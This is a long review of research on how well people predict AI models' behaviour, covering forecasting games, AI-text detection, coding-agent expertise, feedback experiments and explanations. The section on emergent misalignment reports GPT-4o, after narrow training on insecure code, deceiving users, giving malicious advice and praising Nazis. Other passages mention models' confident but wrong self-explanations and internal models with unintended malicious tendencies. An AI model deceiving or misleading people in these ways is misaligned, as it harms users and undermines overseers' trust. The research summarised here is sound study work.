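But that definition is broad. Someone who used ChatGPT twice a week to draft emails counted the same as someone who worked with it all day. Participants also chose how much they used AI and estimated that use themselves, and the study didn't record whether they had ever seen a model bet or divide money. The study shows that people who used AI on two or more days a week weren't much better at forecasting an unnamed chatbot's choices than people who used it less. It provides little evidence about people who have handed hundreds of decisions to one assistant and watched the results.

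### Specialists predicting a model's mistakes

Specialists might predict a system better than ordinary users because they know how it works and have read about its faults. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a system that answers questions about images. Separately from their main experiments, they asked two researchers to do a short version of one task, predicting whether the system would answer each question correctly. The researcher who specialised in such systems was right 80% of the time, while a computer vision researcher from outside that speciality was right 60% of the time.

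Neither researcher got feedback during the test. In the full version of the task, always predicting that the model would answer correctly would have scored 58%, and untrained members of the public scored 63%. The second researcher's general knowledge of computer vision therefore seems to have helped little.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that familiarity plays a critical role, but they offered the comparison only as an anecdote, and two people are too few to support that conclusion. If the short version had 20 questions, for example, the gap would be four answers. The specialist may also have learned about the system more from publications than from use, since researchers already knew that it often relied on the first few words of a question and tended to answer "white" when asked about a colour. Each question also had a correct answer, so the task concerned the system's reliability.

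*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), an online game, is a larger test of forecasts about reliability. Players gave the probability that GPT-4, then a leading model, would solve each of 28 problems, such as finding the best move in tic-tac-toe or splitting a restaurant bill. Each forecast's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. A player who always says 50% scores 0.69 per question. A player who says 90% scores 0.11 if right but 2.30 if wrong.

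In Carlini's results, the players' average loss was worse than 0.69, the loss from answering 50%, on 26 of the 28 questions. Across all the questions it was about 1.4, the same as giving the correct outcome a probability of 25% each time. A few very confident errors can produce such an average, so most players may have leaned the right way on many questions, but as a group they were badly calibrated. The players were visitors to a computer scientist's website and probably knew more about AI than most people, but the results don't separate experienced players from newcomers.

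Researchers also struggle to forecast the outcomes of experiments in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), human experts and a system built on a language model judged which of two research ideas, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, would score higher on a set of tests. The system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and beat the experts by a large margin. Only some of these forecasts depend on how a model behaves, so an expert could know a particular model's habits well and still do badly.

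### Researchers did not expect emergent misalignment

A closer case involves a model's values. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model then deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

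Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues described the experiment to other people and asked them to predict the result, without revealing that they already had a surprising one. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in the summer of 2026, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he didn't think anyone had predicted the effect in theory, and that people in the "little survey" had not expected it. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, describes the respondents as experts and reports that their answers showed the result was highly unexpected.

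This is evidence about decision tendencies in a broad sense, because the result concerns how a model responds and acts when nobody has asked for harm. Unlike in most accounts of surprise, people made their predictions before they knew the answer, so hindsight couldn't make the result seem obvious. But the researchers asked for predictions because they had found something strange, and a survey about an unusually surprising result can't show how often experts are wrong about ordinary ones. The survey also had no comparison group of people who knew less about AI, who might have done no better.

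Respondents also had a different task from users, because they had to predict how further training would change a model. Someone could know GPT-4o's usual choices very well without knowing that. According to Evans, the effect mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Weaker models showed much less of it after training on the same code, although other narrow sets of bad behaviour did produce it in them. Even the affected models gave good answers some of the time. A researcher who concluded from the first result that narrow bad training makes a model broadly bad would still have made several wrong predictions.

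Evans now suggests, as a partial explanation, that training on the flawed code may change the character the model plays. The model may learn to play a generally malicious assistant more easily than one that is malicious only when writing code. This is plausible, but Evans proposed it after the result was known, and he says researchers don't fully understand the effect.

### Frequent users recognise a model's writing

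The benefit of experience is much clearer when people try to recognise model-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine people to read news and magazine articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. In the first round, all nine judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart.

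Four of the nine participants either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. The other five often used models for writing and editing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. Nobody told them during the study which answers were right.

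The occasional users were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.03 against 4.39 on a five-point scale, even though they were far less accurate and did little better than chance. They also had mistaken ideas about how models write. For instance, they expected models to make more grammatical errors than humans, when models made fewer. They also treated any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which particular words models overuse.

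The difference is large, but the study doesn't show that use accounts for all of it. Russell and colleagues began with five people, one of whom did almost perfectly, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds to that person's. The group had experience of editing and copywriting as well as of AI, and people who work with prose may notice style more readily. A trial that randomly assigned people to months of writing with a model would separate the effect of use from that of experience with prose.

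The skill also carried over unevenly to other models. One frequent user who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary did worse on articles by Claude, catching 80% and mistaking 30% of the human ones for AI. Three others who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7%. Four of the five still caught at least 90% of the articles by o1-Pro, a reasoning model OpenAI released during the study. The fifth had caught between 87% and 100% in earlier rounds but caught only 17% of these, because they relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. When the researchers had o1-Pro make its articles sound more human, that person caught none.

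Recognising a model's output is a different task from forecasting its choice. A reader who recognises AI text can examine the finished text and only has to say which of two sources produced it, whereas someone forecasting a model's bet must name the stake before seeing any output. Someone could easily identify a message as ChatGPT's from its phrasing and still be unable to predict how much ChatGPT would bet.

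Everyday use also teaches people more about a model's writing style than about its decisions. Someone who edits a model's replies every day sees thousands of examples that they know the model wrote, but may never see it divide money. This would explain why experience goes with a large advantage in Russell and colleagues' study and almost none in He and colleagues' experiment. It remains a conjecture, since nobody has given both tests to the same people.

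### Expertise in Claude Code is knowledge of the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software at a user's direction. More expert users succeeded more often, but neither the definition of expertise nor that of success involved predicting what Claude would do.

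A model read each session's transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The rating measures expertise in the session's subject, not how long the person has used Claude. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they specify exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and notice the case the program gets wrong.

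Under the strictest measure, "verified success", the user had to be judged to have achieved their goal, with firm evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached it 4% of the time and experts 15%. The comparisons adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, its subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

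Experts may succeed partly because they anticipate what Claude will do. They may also write clearer instructions, choose better goals or catch mistakes afterwards, as the accountant did, none of which requires predicting Claude. Success could also partly explain the apparent expertise, because a session that goes well gives the user more chances to look competent. Intermediate users had most of the experts' advantage over novices, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough.

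Technical background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Programmers probably have more experience with coding tools on average, so the small gap weakly suggests that people can get good results from an agent without that experience. However, Anthropic didn't compare new and long-standing users, and a difference in success rates couldn't show who predicts Claude better.

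In such sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Many of these decisions have no single correct answer. Researchers could occasionally ask users to predict Claude's next choice, to test whether accuracy rises with months of use and whether knowledge of the task or knowledge of Claude matters more.

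### The case for tacit knowledge

Some people who spend long periods exploring models believe they learn things that planned tests miss. In their view, a user who has seen a model respond to arguments, jokes, pressure and odd requests gets a sense of its character, as one does with a colleague. This knowledge would be tacit, so the user could apply it without being able to state it fully. Asking routine questions two days a week would not provide it, so the result from He and colleagues would not be evidence against this view.

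Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for long exploratory conversations with models, defended part of this view in a comment on emergent misalignment. In the comment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Janus said that researchers should expect to notice odd things as they work and then investigate them, because people's ability to think of the most interesting questions in advance is "feeble in the face of sheer complexity".

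The argument gives a good reason to explore models in search of questions, since nobody can test for a behaviour that hasn't occurred to them, but forecasting the answers is a different skill. A person might be excellent at noticing strange behaviour because they keep failing to predict it. If models are too complex for people to know what to ask, people may also find it hard to predict what the models will choose.

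Russell and colleagues' study provides some evidence that frequent users have tacit knowledge of AI models, though of their writing style rather than their decisions. The researchers turned the users' written explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o to help it detect AI articles. With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 80% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles but only 3% of those edited to sound more human. The people who had supplied the explanations, deciding by majority vote, caught all of the edited ones. Perhaps they knew more than they wrote down, although GPT-4o may have applied the guidebook badly.

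People can also use a model for a long time without noticing one of its tendencies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans described models that Anthropic had trained to help with any request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure how dangerous an unrestricted model might be. The models also had somewhat malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended, and Evans said the people using them inside the company hadn't realised this. These users were specialists with unusually good access, but they were measuring the models' abilities and may have had little reason to explore their character.

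Claims of tacit knowledge can be tested, because a forecast can be scored even if the forecaster can't explain it. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes a suitable procedure, intended mainly for AI developers and regulators. Forecasters see the results of some initial tests of a model and then predict its results on different tests, without being allowed to run them. A judge compares their scores with those of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

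Researchers could test the case for exploration by recruiting people who have talked to one model for hundreds of hours, heavy users who have done only routine work with it, and people who have never used it. The new tests would have to include choices without correct answers, such as how the model divides money or responds to a threat, and each forecaster would give a probability for each outcome. Chan warns that people may predict such results so poorly that individual scores hardly differ. If so, that would count against the idea that long conversation gives people a usable sense of what a model will choose.

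## Can people learn a model's behaviour from examples, feedback and explanations?

In a feedback experiment, a researcher asks people to predict what a system will do, shows them what it did, repeats this many times and then tests them on new cases. People learn this way, sometimes quickly. But the published experiments test whether people can predict when a system will be right or what it will answer, not how much it will gamble or give away.

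### Fifty examples with feedback

The first experiments of this kind predate chatbots. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers had tried to make AI systems understand people but had neglected helping people understand AI systems. They studied a system that answered questions about images. It got 62% right on a standard test, which was competitive at the time, while people got 83%.

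The system's answers followed predictable patterns that a person might learn. It could give only 1,000 different answers, and it could not reply that a question made no sense. If someone asked about the colour of a woman's shirt in a picture without a woman, it would still name a colour.

In a 2018 experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw 100 images, 50 for training and then 50 for testing, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?" Some people predicted whether an AI system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each training prediction, people in the feedback groups learned what the system had done, but nobody got feedback during the test.

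| Method of prediction | Will the system be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the likeliest response overall | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Always give the system's commonest answer to that question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People trained with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback made people 13 percentage points more accurate at predicting the system's reliability and 30 points more accurate at predicting its answers. Part of the gain in predicting answers came from learning the system's vocabulary. People learned, for example, that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and never with a clock time. But someone who knew only the system's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, and trained people scored 51%, so they must also have learned which kinds of image led to which answers.

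Predicting this system's answers is somewhat like predicting a decision tendency. The researchers paired questions with images at random, and earlier work had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, such as a question about an umbrella that isn't in the image. These questions have no correct answer, so people had to learn how the system responded to them. Still, naming the colour of a missing umbrella involves no trade-off between money and risk. The system also always gave the same answer to the same image and question, whereas a chatbot's answer can change from one run to the next.

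The training also covered only one question, and the test used the same question with new images. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone who had learned how the system answered a question about rain could predict its answers about umbrellas. Each person took part only once, for between 10 and 25 minutes on average, so the experiment also doesn't show how long the knowledge lasted.

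Some participants also saw one of three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. The other two were maps of the parts of the image that had influenced the system. None of the explanations significantly improved either kind of prediction, whether or not people also had feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

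The bar chart had little chance of helping, because a small neural network trained to predict the system's failures from the same five numbers was right only 61% of the time. A similar network given the probabilities of all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time, but nobody could take in 1,000 numbers for every image.

### People revise their beliefs too little

The image experiments compared people with and without training, but didn't measure how much each example changed a person's beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this for beliefs about an assistant's reliability. In the study, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day of travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of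 the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images.

Each task had ten trials, for a total of 7,200. On each trial, people either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Their version, the Beta-Binomial model, treats a starting belief as a count of imagined past successes and failures. Someone whose belief is worth 8 successes and 2 failures expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time. If the assistant then fails once, the count becomes 8 successes out of 11, and the belief should fall to 72.7%. A person who revises at half the Bayesian rate would lower their estimate only to about 76.4%. Under Bayes' rule, a success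 would move the belief less, to 9 out of 11 or 81.8%, because the person already expected success.

The same 80% belief could also carry much less weight. If it counts for only one past case, a single failure should cut it to 40%. To measure how firmly people held their starting beliefs, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong.

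People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as their answers to the two hypothetical questions implied they would. The estimated rate was 0.52 (standard error 0.06), where 1 would match the formula based on those answers. The rate was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers were less strict about excluding people whose answers were inconsistent.

Measurement error may explain some of this shortfall. People's guesses about how they would react only roughly indicate how certain they are, and random errors in the benchmark push the estimated rate below 1.

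Slow revision is one reason ten trials may not be enough. Another is that even a perfect learner needs many examples to correct a firmly held wrong belief. Suppose the person whose belief is worth 8 successes and 2 failures works on the grammar task and sees three right answers and seven wrong ones. A perfect Bayesian would end with 11 successes out of 20, or 55%, still far above the true 30%. Someone who made only half of each revision would end at 67.5%.

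Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because the assistant's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on another. That standard seems too strict for people who didn't know how the researchers had scripted the answers. A system that does well at one kind of task is often good at others, so past experience with it is a reasonable starting point, although it misled people in this experiment.

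Carrying over what they saw in one case to another could mislead users just as much about decision tendencies. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o staked less than people in the smaller bet but more in the larger one. A user who watched only the smaller bet and concluded that GPT-4o was more cautious than people would have been wrong about the larger bet.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people revise such beliefs. The size of the revision should depend on how much weight the original expectation carries. Suppose a user expects a stake of 36 tokens and sees the model stake 12. The new estimate should be about 34 tokens if the expectation carries the weight of ten earlier observations, and 24 if it carries the weight of one. Users who know that a model repeats itself closely under the same prompt should revise further still, because they can then predict its next choice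 almost entirely from a single one.

### Explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

Unlike the image system, a chatbot can explain its answers in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's other answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer, and then predicted its answer to a related question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The task concerns the content of answers, because the instructions told people to predict what the model would answer even if they thought that answer was wrong.

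With explanations, people became much more confident in their predictions but only slightly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the task for longer, because the explanations came in the second phase.

The effect depended on how the researchers had written the second question:

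| How the second question differed from the first | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

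After small edits to a question, the model's answer was still easy to guess, often because people could assume it would stay the same. When a question reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, and explanations barely helped. Each row is based on 100 predictions, so the differences between the gains are uncertain.

Participants' notes help explain the pattern. An explanation was useful when it contained a rule that also answered the second question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned that eligible students can get free or reduced-price school lunches, and a participant used this to work out how it would answer whether students are guaranteed lunch. But in another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

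Larger studies have used AI models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Five other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, both with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

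(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The explanations helped for all 18 models, by 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

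Most of these cases had a correct answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease. But one of the seven sets did concern a decision tendency, because it consisted of dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups of people. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die by going straight or kill four women by swerving. It went straight, and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again. Across the models Mayne and colleagues examined for such failures, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

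*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reported a less favourable result for open-ended requests on which models had made mistakes or behaved unusually. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI predictors. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, each pair of cases differed in at most two listed features, such as a patient's age, and the explanation could point to the one that mattered. There is no such list for surprising behaviour in an open-ended task, although this is where a user might most want an explanation.

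Results from AI predictors may not apply to people. Hong and Roth also had two language models do their prediction task. Explanations improved the accuracy of the weaker one by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people answered, an AI judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed yes or no at random.

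Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would, and then compare its explanation with the one they would give. They tested this with 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. Some of them saw a map of the regions that had most influenced the classifier.

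The theory uses Bayes' rule again. The probability that a person gives to a label is proportional to

(probability of the label without a map) × (similarity between the map and the region people would mark for that label),

where the second term shrinks exponentially as the two regions differ more. If the map highlights an area that nobody would point to as evidence of a toaster, people become less inclined to think that the classifier saw a toaster. For one photograph, the map moved participants from "toaster" to "quill", which was correct. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers.

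This strongly supports the theory's account of how people read maps, but it gives weaker support to the idea that they begin with self-projection. The researchers took the starting belief from other participants' average guesses about the classifier, so the correlation would look the same if everyone had projected the average person instead of themselves. The two kinds of projection are also harder to tell apart here than in a choice about money, because people mostly agree on what a photograph shows.

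### Being told and finding out by use

Another approach is to tell people how a system behaves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of when a system tends to fail, so their experiment concerns reliability. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw answers from a simulated AI, and a third saw the same answers along with descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

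Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks or pictures of two similar woodpeckers. The descriptions appeared with each difficult case.

People who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. This comparison measures the combined benefit of the AI and the descriptions, though. Compared with people who had only the AI, people who had both were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks.

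The best evidence that describing a model's behaviour to people helps comes from the woodpeckers in the bird-identification task. People who saw only the AI's answers for these birds followed its mistakes and did worse than people working alone, while those who also saw descriptions of the AI's behaviour avoided this. One participant without descriptions worked out through use that the AI recognised the general type of bird but might confuse the species. Most people in that group, however, did not notice the problem with woodpeckers.

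A description doesn't help if people fail to act on it. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who believed that the AI was 20% accurate on a certain kind of review could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. Yet people with descriptions did no better on those reviews than the other groups. Their gains came on the ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more often, perhaps because they were reassured when they saw no warning.

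Descriptions also worked better with practice. In the review task, people with and without them started at about the same accuracy, but those with descriptions then pulled ahead, improving by about 0.6 percentage points per case. They reported no more trust in the AI than the other group, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change. Because participants saw the descriptions again with every relevant case, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered them.

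A company could describe decision tendencies in the same way, for example by telling users that an assistant usually splits money evenly but stakes very little on small bets. Users would then not need to see many bets first, but someone would have to update the description whenever the model or its instructions changed. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such descriptions improve people's forecasts.

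A newer experiment concerns a chatbot's character, which is closer to a decision tendency than accuracy is. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activity, on a scale from −1 to 1.

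The conversation didn't make people more accurate. For an ordinary assistant, the typical error was 0.57 before the conversation and 0.64 after it, when the researchers compared the later ratings with the average score over the conversation. For a chatbot instructed to express opinions and play any role, the error rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

In a second session, one group saw a chart of the scores predicted from the instructions, another saw a chart that changed with each message, and a third saw no chart. The groups with charts rated the chatbot about a third of a standard deviation more accurately, and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. By the end, people without charts rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, and also trusted it slightly more. People with charts showed no such rise in confidence.

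The charts displayed the same kind of scores that the researchers used to grade people's ratings, so people who watched a chart could do better partly by reading the answer from it. They could have improved without learning anything about the chatbot that they could use once the chart was gone.

The internal scores may also be a poor measure of what users care about. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, although its internal empathy score was negative throughout the conversation. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but they also note that the chatbot's replies seemed supportive on the surface. If the goal is to know how the chatbot will reply, the participant's rating may have been accurate. The second rating also described a conversation that had already happened, so even a perfectly accurate one wouldn't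 show that a participant could predict the next conversation.

### Feedback on a model's social choices

No published experiment appears to have asked people to predict how a model will gamble or divide money, shown them what it did, and then tested them on new choices. The image experiments could easily be adapted to do this by having people predict the model's stakes or gifts instead of its answers about umbrellas. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game, people could learn what the models had picked only after making all their predictions.

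The closest substitute is an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, in which 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

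GPT-5.2's behaviour was fairly easy to learn. It began at least nine out of ten games by cooperating and rarely defected first. Its play best fitted tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Against such an opponent, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points per game, while always defecting earns an average of 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later one). A player who knew the model's strategy and wanted only points should therefore have cooperated.

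When people couldn't communicate with GPT-5.2, they cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Many evidently didn't act as though they were sure of its strategy, but they didn't necessarily predict it badly. Some may have expected it to cooperate and tried to exploit that, without realising how it would respond.

A single chat before each game raised cooperation to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because GPT-5.2 predictably starts by cooperating and follows the rule it has stated. If so, people learned what it would do largely by being told. The increase appeared in the first round of each game and didn't fade with experience, which also suggests it came more from the conversation than from watching the model's moves.

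People who could chat before every round also treated GPT-5.2 differently from a human partner. About 40% of those paired with the model played in a way best described as cooperating whatever their partner did, compared with 15% of those paired with another person. They may have learned that they could rely on the model to cooperate. However, it defected so rarely that few of them had to respond to a defection, and for the rest, the data can't show whether they would have retaliated. The main results concern what people did and wrote. Asking them to predict the model's next move before each round would have shown what they expected.

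## Why can wrong expectations survive repeated evidence?

People who misread an AI's behavior may never form accurate expectations, however many examples they see, whereas people who only revise their beliefs too slowly will get close with enough examples. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that users misread an AI's successes and failures because they assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the AI. They call this human projection. Their experiments concern reliability rather than decision tendencies, because every task has a correct or useful answer.

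### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

Dreyfuss and Raux's argument starts from how people judge each other. Their ability model follows the same logic as the test-theory formula for reliability. It assumes that a person has a single level of ability in a subject such as mathematics, and that the chance of solving a problem rises with ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Solving a hard problem is therefore better evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is better evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

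Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. A teacher who knows nothing else should expect the student to solve a hard problem 40% of the time. If the student fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 20%, because weak students fail easy problems four times as often. If the student instead fails a hard problem, the chance drops only to 33%. The teacher should then put the chance of solving the next hard problem at 28% after the easy failure and 33% after the hard one.

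This is sound reasoning about students, but it can go wrong with an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people judge how difficult a task is for an AI as

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, people judge the AI exactly as the teacher judges the student. At 0, they know what the AI itself finds hard. If the AI finds both sets of problems equally difficult, failing an easy one is no worse a sign than failing a hard one, and anyone who projects will overreact to it. People with only a vague idea of what an AI finds hard have some reason to rely on what they know about humans, so λ should be highest among those who know least about AI.

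To test this, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, while people solved 67%. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

In the belief experiment, 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, when they should have stayed near 80%. For every ten-point rise in difficulty for humans, people lowered their estimates by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 points for a person. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may partly reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics. The 10% of participants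 most optimistic about other people lowered their estimates by only 3.5 points.

People's estimates explained 39% of the variation in human success across problems, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because human success on each problem is an average over many people, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer.

Participants then saw one more result, from either an easy or a hard problem, and revised an earlier estimate. The researchers' regressions suggest that a success raised estimates for ChatGPT by about 13 points more if the problem was hard for people than if it was easy. A failure lowered them by about 5 points more if the problem was easy. The effect of failing an easy problem is therefore real but fairly small, and succeeding on a hard one seems to mislead people more.

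### Sixty decisions with feedback

It takes more than one result to show whether a wrong belief lasts. In a second experiment, participants saw 60 problems, 30 from a set people find easy and 30 from a set people find hard. For each problem, they chose either a random person or the AI to solve it, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each.

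At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems from each set. The table shows how many successes they could expect.

| Final choice | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for all | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for all | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for easy, people for hard | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how they presented the AI. One group met it as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. For the other group, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed every reference to a human being. Of the 59 people who met Morgan, 34% chose the AI for everything, which the researchers call over-adoption, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

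This is evidence that people don't always project to the same extent, since a name and a logo should otherwise make no difference. The black-box label also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could have reduced over-adoption, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations. The evidence that the black-box label improved choices is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced over-adoption but didn't increase the share of best choices, apparently because many participants misjudged which set people found harder. The researchers then labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and recruited the smaller sample described above.

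The experiment also shows how much people learned. The table gives their average beliefs about success rates, and its last two rows come from the group that met Morgan.

| Belief about | Before | After 30 decisions | After 60 decisions | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan, easy problems | 89% | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| Morgan, hard problems | 79% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Black box, easy problems | 75% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
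| Black box, hard problems | 63% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| People, easy problems | 75% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| People, hard problems | 53% | 49% | 48% | 23% |

Experience corrected most of the participants' error about the AI, Morgan. They began by overestimating its performance on easy problems by 23 points and ended within 5 points of the truth, with most of the improvement in the first half. But their final estimates for those problems were almost equal, at 71% for Morgan and 72% for people, so choosing the AI for everything would have seemed nearly as good as splitting the work.

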